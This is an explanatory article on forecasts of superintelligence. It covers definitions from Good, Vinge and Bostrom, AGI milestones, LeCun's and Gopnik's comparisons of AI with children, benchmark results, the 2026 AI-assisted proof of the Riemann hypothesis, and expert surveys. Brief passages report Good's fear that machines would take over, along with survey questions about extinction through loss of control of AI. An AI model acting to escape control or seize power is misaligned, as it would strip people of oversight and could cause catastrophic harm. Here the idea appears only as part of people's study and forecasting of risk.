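# Will AI Surpass Human Thinking? Forecasts of Superintelligence and the Reactions They Provoke

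## What is being forecast, and in what terms

Superintelligence is the usual name for a hypothetical machine that would think far better than people about nearly everything. Those who study or build AI disagree about whether it will ever exist, when it might arrive and how much warning there would be. Some expect AI to go on lacking abilities that a small child has, while others expect it to surpass human thinking within a few years. They disagree partly because they use words differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters often use the same term for different events. They also found that even when the terms are clear, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

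### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the central idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in machine capability as each machine builds its successor. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

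Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the Singularity. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use of the term to a magazine piece of January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the people count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He also distinguished two meanings of "superhuman". A mind like ours that only ran much faster would have what he called weak superhumanity, while strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. To illustrate the difference,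 he suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed might go through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight.

Most forecasters now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It leaves open what the intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The standard wording comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: a superintelligence "greatly exceeds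 the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "greatly" excludes a machine that is only slightly better than the best people, but "virtually all" might still allow one that is bad at a few things, such as telling jokes.

### Milestones short of superintelligence

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an earlier stage than superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches capable humans across most mental work, but there is no agreed threshold. Sarma and colleagues list eight related definitions. One, from OpenAI's founding charter, requires AI to do "most economically valuable work" at human level or above. Another requires a change to society as large as the Industrial Revolution. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

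Survey designers have tried to define their terms more strictly. When Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, they avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms were associated with particular camps. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, later kept the label but required that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Recent forecasts of when HLMI will arrive generally use this stricter definition.

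*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the group's 2023 survey, also covers the full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a job counts once a machine could do it, even if every employer still hires a person. They also set aside work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The survey's dates for the two milestones are about seventy years apart, even though the milestones sound nearly identical.

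A narrower measure is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In December 2025, the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. The model would therefore fail at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it may spend far less time on them.

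Good results on software do not carry over to everything else, because AI has so far been far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Sarma and colleagues cite a scale, based on a psychological model of human cognition, on which a well-educated adult is the standard for AGI. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57% on it, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. For an intelligence explosion, though, skill at AI research matters more than average ability. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Such a system could be weak in other areas and still speed up the research that fixes those weaknesses.

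### Three questions in one

"Will AI surpass us?" combines three questions: whether AI will exceed human thinking in all areas, how soon, and how quickly the world would then change.

People disagree about whether AI will surpass human thinking largely because they disagree about how far current methods can go. Developers have improved AI models by training them with more computing power and data, and the gains have followed regular patterns over several orders of magnitude. Some see no reason for these gains to stop short of general intelligence. Others think today's systems lack something that more computing power and data will not supply, such as a working model of the physical world or a grasp of cause and effect.

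A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually given as a year and a probability. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that a timeline may refer to. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then businesses and the public adopt it. Finally, its effects on work or security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when its effects will appear. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

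How quickly the world would change depends partly on how fast AI improves after reaching human level. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a scenario in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, though he allowed that the transition might be gradual. Those who expect slower progress point to bottlenecks, which are slow steps that limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. If each new idea needs a month-long experiment, thinking of ideas a thousand times faster saves little time. On this view, superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI that can do all AI research.

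The other speed is how quickly people adopt AI, and the precedents conflict. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole industries, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is not quite fair, since opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new machine. AI could also improve quickly inside a few laboratories while adoption lagged, in which case outsiders would see little of the progress until late.

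Four broad answers cover most of the range.

| Answer | Does AI exceed people across the board? | How soon? | How does the world change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | No | No date | Present tools spread, with few new ones |
| AI stays a useful but uneven tool | No, only at some tasks | No date | Gradually, one kind of work at a time |
| AI surpasses people over decades | Yes | From about the 2040s | Over years or decades, with time to adapt |
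| AI surpasses people within a few years | Yes | Late 2020s or early 2030s | Perhaps within months or a few years |

Although Vinge was confident in his forecast, he also described how progress could stall. In this scenario, hardware improvement would level off because engineers could no longer manage the complexity of their designs, and people would have very powerful machines that never "woke up". He thought this would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress. Sarma and colleagues consider a long stagnation still plausible and name a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash among the possible causes.

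People often hold mixed views. Some economists, for example, accept that AGI may come soon but expect regulation, the cost of reorganising firms and the time it takes to build physical things to delay its effects until the 2040s or later. It is still useful to separate believers, who expect superintelligence within a few decades, from sceptics, who do not, regardless of whether people in either group fear or welcome the prospect.

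### Expectation and reaction

Forecasts also differ in how much they fear or hope for the outcome, and Good's view shifted from hope towards fear over his career. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he stressed the dangers along with the promise and suggested founding an association to deal with them. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out there. The film-maker James Barrat later got a copy from Good's former assistant, as he recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In the note, Good still expected the machine to be built, but he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the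 machines from taking over.

Four invented people illustrate how forecasts and reactions can combine. A software engineer expects superintelligence by 2032 and collects signatures for a ban. Her brother, a kidney specialist, gives the same year and wants the laboratories to hurry, since many of his patients will not live much longer than that. A translator is certain that AI will never be more than an uneven tool, but dreads it because her clients have begun to accept its flawed translations at a tenth of her price. A schoolteacher expects as little of AI as the translator does and is delighted that it can draft worksheets.

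New evidence about dates would not settle the argument between the engineer and her brother. The engineer and the translator would both tell a pollster that they are worried about AI, though the engineer fears a machine that can do everything and the translator fears one that does her job badly. Pollsters who ask only about worry therefore cannot distinguish believers from sceptics.

The same person can be both hopeful and worried about superhuman AI. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that about two-thirds of researchers thought good outcomes from it were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

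### How to read a forecast

A person's median forecast is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. A group's median forecast is the middle answer, with half of the members earlier and half later. Müller and Bostrom's survey shows why the median is more informative than the average. The median answer for the year by which HLMI, in that survey's looser sense, had an even chance of existing was 2040, while the average was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very distant dates made the average four decades later than the median, and no date could be early enough to offset them. Both figures omit the 4% who ticked "never".

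A median can mislead when it is reported without its spread. Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' curves of probability over time and got a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which leaves a 50% chance that it comes after 2047 or never. If 2028 begins without HLMI, the forecast will not have failed, because the probability of that outcome was 90%. A single forecast of this kind is therefore very hard to mark right or wrong, and a forecaster's reliability shows only over many questions. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and they are generally not AI specialists. Their records come mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, and skill at those may not extend to an event without precedent.

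Some of the spread in forecasts comes from inputs that nobody knows well. In 1998 Bostrom estimated how much computing power would match a brain. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, working from the retina, put the figure at 10¹⁴, a thousand times lower. If computers doubled in power every 12 to 18 months, as Bostrom assumed, the fastest machines would match the brain between 2004 and 2008 on Moravec's figure and between 2015 and 2024 on the higher one. The gap between the estimates moved the date by only 11 to 16 years because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. These dates cover hardware alone. How long the software would take was a separate guess, with no steady trend to base it on.

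Many forecasts also hold only if some condition is met. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if that pace lasts, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if a more recent acceleration lasts. Both surveys of experts asked respondents to date HLMI on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption," so a reader who thinks a great war is likely has reason to expect later dates.

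A forecast can also be conditional on an event that is itself uncertain. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, assuming HLMI occurs, and the median answer was 75%. If a forecaster accepts that figure regardless of when HLMI arrives, and gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, the chance of both steps by 2070 is at least 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. It is higher if the forecaster thinks HLMI could arrive after 2040 and still lead to such machines by 2070. Anyone who quotes the 75% without its condition may therefore be reporting twice the probability that the forecaster holds.

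## The comparison of AI with a small child

Many people who doubt that superintelligence is near explain their doubt by comparing AI with a toddler, an infant or a pet. The comparison can express three separate claims: that today's systems lack some abilities that a small child has, that present methods cannot supply those abilities, and that AI will therefore stay below human thinking. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect engineers to add the missing abilities within a few years.

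### Who makes the comparison

The best-known advocate of this comparison is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. After 12 years at Meta, he left to start AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to today's language models. *LLM vs. a cat?* (Language Log, 2024) records him comparing such models unfavourably with a cat that February. The post remarks that "smart" covers a lot of ground, since cats cannot summarise the news. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that in February 2026 he asked why, when AI systems can win mathematical Olympiads, there are still no domestic robots, or cars that learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old does. By July he was saying that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can, according to *A four-year-old has seen more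 of the world than ChatGPT* (The Next Web).

LeCun repeated the point in November 2026, after an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, announced that superintelligence had clearly arrived. LeCun replied that it was strange to speak of superintelligence when robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training. The Indian news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported the exchange in Telugu.

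Alison Gopnik is a psychologist at Berkeley who studies children. *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, December 2025) summarises her central idea, that babies learn like scientists, by running experiments and updating their beliefs. In an undated article from the John Templeton Foundation, she says that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it. She would revise her view if a system explored the physical world by itself and changed what it thought as a result, which she says would be more like the autonomous intelligence of a two-year-old.

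Gopnik classes language models with writing, libraries and internet search as "cultural technologies" that give people access to what others have created (quoted in Willison, 2025), rather than ranking them below a toddler on a common scale. *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) tested whether models could discover new tools and new causal structures, and compared their answers with children's. The paper's subtitle describes these as things that models cannot do "yet", but the models it tested are now several generations old.

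### Moravec's paradox

An older version of the comparison comes from Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimate of the brain's computing power appeared earlier. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that engineers would struggle to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old, if they could do it at all. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed it seems hard only because people have not yet become good at it.

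*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) describes how hard a task is for people as at best a weak guide to how hard it is for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, for example, but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. This view is more cautious than popular versions of the paradox, which hold that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse.

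The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks even the evidence for a pattern is poor. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, because they are uninteresting. They also ignore most tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they make no progress on them. That leaves tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, and among those the paradox is bound to look true. Narayanan does not believe superintelligence is imminent. He complains that the paradox alarms people about machine reasoning and gives them false comfort about robots.

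### What leading systems still get wrong

The idea that AI fails at easy things has recent support. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.

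The Google researchers were more interested in consistency. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. In most of these, the model misjudged a position or direction in a picture or miscounted objects. Many were near misses, such as a count off by one.

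These results are weaker evidence about toddlers than they may appear. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores do not show how often models fail at everyday requests. No children took the exam, and a toddler could not have taken it, because many questions involve reading or sorting lists. The people who took it got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, less than the five best models. Nobody measured how consistent people are. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, they would get 16 right in a row about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who understands a question usually gets it right again. Even so, the leading models may already be as reliable as people on such questions.

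Tests of vision alone have found wider gaps. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), which included tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so that score no longer reflects what AI can do. Counting was still a weakness in November, when *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions. Before the researchers updated their results with GPT-6 Astra, there were no correct answers from any model, in any of three attempts, to 62% of the counting questions.

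The gap is clearest in physical skill. When LeCun says there are no domestic robots, he presumably means robots that can do general housework, since robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for decades. According to Andhrajyothy, even Musk recently acknowledged that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus still has problems with safety, design and durability, and that production will therefore be slow. Self-driving cars are further along, but Tesla's Cybercab can drive itself only in limited areas and conditions, whereas a person who has learned to drive in one city can usually manage in another. Yet Narayanan points out that the self-driving cars already on the road are much safer than human drivers.

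### Whether present methods can supply what is missing

LeCun objects to how present AI systems learn. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which is manageable because it can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. No such list exists for the next frame of a video. If a camera turns to show a new part of a room, nobody could predict every detail, and a system trained to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the alternative LeCun favours, which converts a scene into an abstract description that leaves out whatever is unpredictable, then predicts how that description will change. A machine with such a "world model" could work out the result of an action before taking it, as people do when they plan.

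There is some evidence that this approach works, though it comes from LeCun, who has a company to promote. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his statement that the company's video models can already detect physically impossible events. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted in October, in which they claim that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, there may be a cheaper way to teach machines about the physical world, but the expensive way might also work.

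The history of computer vision should also make sceptics careful. Vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, greatly improved object recognition. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they lacked the hardware. Someone who claimed in 1988 that known methods could not teach a machine to see would have been wrong, but nobody could have shown this for more than twenty years.

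In Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning did little for vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions. Vision is still improving by other means. Consistency on the vision questions rose from 74% with GPT-6 Astra to 90% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

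It is also unclear what counts as a present method. In May 2025 LeCun said that "just scaling up" language models would never produce human-level AI (quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). But besides making the models larger, developers have built many systems that generate several lines of reasoning and select the best, and LeCun himself says that systems of this kind are no longer pure language models. If every successful addition counts as a departure from present methods, no result could prove him wrong. His claim is easier to test, though still unsettled, if it means that AI will not reach human level until developers replace next-word prediction as its core method.

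### The mathematics of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according to their report *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

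The proof was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong contributor djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The problems are ranked by how often papers mention them, so the ranking measures fame better than difficulty. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, which doesn't support the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples.

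These results are hard to reconcile with some sceptics' claims. In February 2026 LeCun described language models as largely advanced retrieval systems outside narrow domains, but Claude could not have retrieved a proof that nobody had written. LeCun could answer that mathematics is one of those narrow domains. Gopnik remarked that large models are terrible at thinking of something new, but this now seems true only of the kind of discovery a child makes by handling things.

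Some believers have concluded too much from the same event. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. By Bostrom's definition, however, a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, not just in mathematics.

Even the people who compare AI with children and cats give little support to the claim that it will stay below human thinking. Citing LeCun's comparison with cats as proof that AI will never surpass people leaves out what he told Manyika, that there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He disagrees with the believers in superintelligence about the method and the date. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports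 his forecast from April that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### Why no single mental age fits

Psychologists say a child has a mental age of six if they do as well on a set of tests as an average six-year-old. The idea is useful because children's abilities grow more or less together. A child who can follow a long argument can nearly always count the mugs on a table. AI's abilities do not grow together in this way, as some of the results above show.

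| Task | AI in 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Done, with a mathematician's guidance | Nobody had managed it in 167 years |
| Easy questions, one try each | 96% to 98% for the five best models | 90.8% |
| Visual tasks such as counting regions | 10.6% for the best model tested in July | 96.1% |
| Driving | Safer than people, but only in limited areas | A teenager learns in about 20 hours |
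| General housework | No robot can do it | A ten-year-old can do much of it |

An average of these rows would depend mostly on which rows someone chose to include. For example, LeCun has compared AI with a house cat, an eight-year-old, a ten-year-old and a 17-year-old, depending on the task. He also argues that human intelligence is specialised rather than general, since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) features the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that AI does not think or reason like humans and that researchers need better ways to measure it.

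Kelly and colleagues measured the mismatch directly. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly the reverse order of difficulty. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. This looks like the test of Moravec's paradox that Narayanan wanted, but it has the flaw he described, because the researchers chose questions that seemed easy for people and that some model had failed, which left out most of what is easy or hard for both.

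### The case for perception, physical skill and quick learning

Those who think that a toddler's abilities matter most have a good reply to the mathematical results. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A system can make a huge number of attempts and keep whatever passes, both in training and when it works on a problem. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such checks limits AI in fields like law, where nobody can give a machine instant and accurate verdicts on millions of arguments. Trial and error is even harder in housework, because a failed attempt may cause damage, such as a broken plate. On this view, proving theorems resembles playing chess, which is very difficult for people but has fixed rules and a clear result.

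Outside mathematics, situations keep arising that nobody has prepared for. LeCun says that trainers can cover the common questions but never all the rare ones, and that a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid when given one. In a mild example from Humanity's First Exam, 8% of the wrong answers came from the model solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, and missing the detail that the researchers had changed. A child copes with novelty from the start and needs far less instruction. According to Nautilus, GPT-3, an early language model, was trained on 10,000 to 100,000 times more language than children learn from. If intelligence is mainly the ability to learn new things quickly, a toddler is ahead of AI in the most important respect, regardless of what AI has proved in mathematics.

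The comparison with a small child is a serious argument, but the child's advantage in data is smaller than it looks. LeCun estimates that the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that roughly as much information reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years. For a child who is awake 12 hours a day, that is about 1.6 million bytes every second. A child who learns a word after hearing it a few times therefore already has enormous experience of the things words describe. Machines could get much of that experience from video, which is what LeCun's company is trying to do.

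The reply also depends on what AI would need to do. A robot that replaces a plumber has to see well, use its hands and work in unfamiliar kitchens. An AI that speeds up AI research may need none of this, because most of the work is reasoning and writing code, although slow experiments could still hold it back. Superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense would need human-level perception, since seeing and understanding a scene is part of cognition, but it might never need manual dexterity.

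## What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys should be a better guide to what most AI researchers think than public arguments between well-known figures such as LeCun and Musk. Researchers have been answering such surveys for over fifty years, but their forecasts vary so much with the wording of the question and the choice of respondents that no single date represents the opinion of the field.

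### The first questionnaires

Müller and Bostrom looked up earlier surveys before running their own. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, partly about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people voted on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% said never, and another 41% said in more than 50 years.

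Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 were much less sceptical. Only 4% said that HLMI, which that survey defined more loosely, would never have a 50% chance of existing. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
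| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied the most replies. People who attend these conferences usually already think AGI is worth pursuing, and without their replies the median would have been closer to 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, also objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. Some sceptics did not take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to fill in the form and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom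 then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show how the rest would have responded.

Even in this small survey, respondents' fear of HLMI depended on more than how soon they expected it. Participants at the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors expected HLMI at almost the same time, but the conference participants thought a catastrophe was more than twice as likely.

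### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, sent in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. In 2022 the team contacted half of the authors at the same two conferences, and in 2023 it contacted every author it could reach from six leading conferences and journals. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about risk would have no special reason to reply, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

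| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

To produce these dates, the team asked each person for three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. It then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, which gave a probability for every year, and averaged everyone's curves. The group's date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which can be far from the date the middle respondent would give.

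Suppose one researcher is certain HLMI will arrive in 2035 and two are certain it will arrive in 2135. The average curve rises to 33% in 2035, stays there for a century and passes 50% only in 2135. If one of the two later forecasts changes to 2035, the group's 50% date becomes 100 years earlier. Real answers are less extreme, but the curve is nearly flat at distant dates, so small changes in the answers can still move those dates a lot. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, so another analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

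The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys and may explain the jump, though the surveys are not proof of this. The wider choice of conferences does not explain it, because in 2023 authors from the two original conferences gave almost exactly the same date as authors from the others. Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later.

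A steady group forecast can also hide individuals changing their minds. In 2019 another team surveyed a new set of researchers, whose combined forecast gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2060, close to the 2016 result. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076 after three years of rapid progress, while newcomers to the survey kept the overall figure steady.

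AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it held a fourth round of the survey in 2024 and will publish the results soon. The October 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds did not include them. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and the researchers who gave them had not seen AI prove famous conjectures.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour an even chance by 2116. Respondents in all three rounds put full automation more than sixty years after HLMI, yet the two should be nearly the same event, with full automation coming no later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too.

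The team randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and the gap should not come from one group being more sceptical by nature. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for it, but they describe two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people estimated a date for full automation, they had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, as well as for an occupation they named themselves as likely to be among the last to be automated.

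The second difference seems more important. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably base their date for full automation on that job, while "every task" is abstract and brings no particular obstacle to mind. Respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs as the last to be automated, followed by jobs in science, so many AI researchers expected work like their own to outlast nearly everything else. They may know best how hard that work is, or they may find it easier to imagine a machine replacing someone else.

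The gap also looks larger in years than in probability. At the 10% level, the two dates are ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. At the 50% level, they are 69 years apart because the curve for full automation is so flat by then that a modest difference in confidence adds decades to the date.

A third, indirect forecast came from respondents' estimates of how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. The survey team projected the remaining progress at the same pace and got a median of 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI (2047) and far from the 93 they gave for full automation (2116). The projection doesn't show which date is right, since AI could reach human level in most areas long before it could do everything. Still, anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers should also quote 2116.

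### Asking for a year or for a probability

A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave its probability 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so the two questions should produce the same forecast. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

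A possible reason is that people asked for a year assume the event will happen and estimate only the date, while being asked for a probability prompts them to doubt it at every step. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate forecasts, so the team averages the two. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates, and they also used the easier definition of HLMI. Their 2040 and the later survey's 2047 are therefore less similar than they appear.

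Questions about danger are at least as sensitive to wording. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts put three versions of a question about extinction to different people. The median probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, the median rose to 10%. These answers are inconsistent for the group as a whole, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Describing how the outcome would happen probably made it easier to picture.

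Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but many of those who wrote 5% may have meant only that the danger is small but not zero.

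Wording matters less when measuring change. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so a shift between rounds is informative even if the forecast from any single round is not. Among respondents asked to name years, the expected wait for HLMI shortened by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, excluding the most extreme answers.

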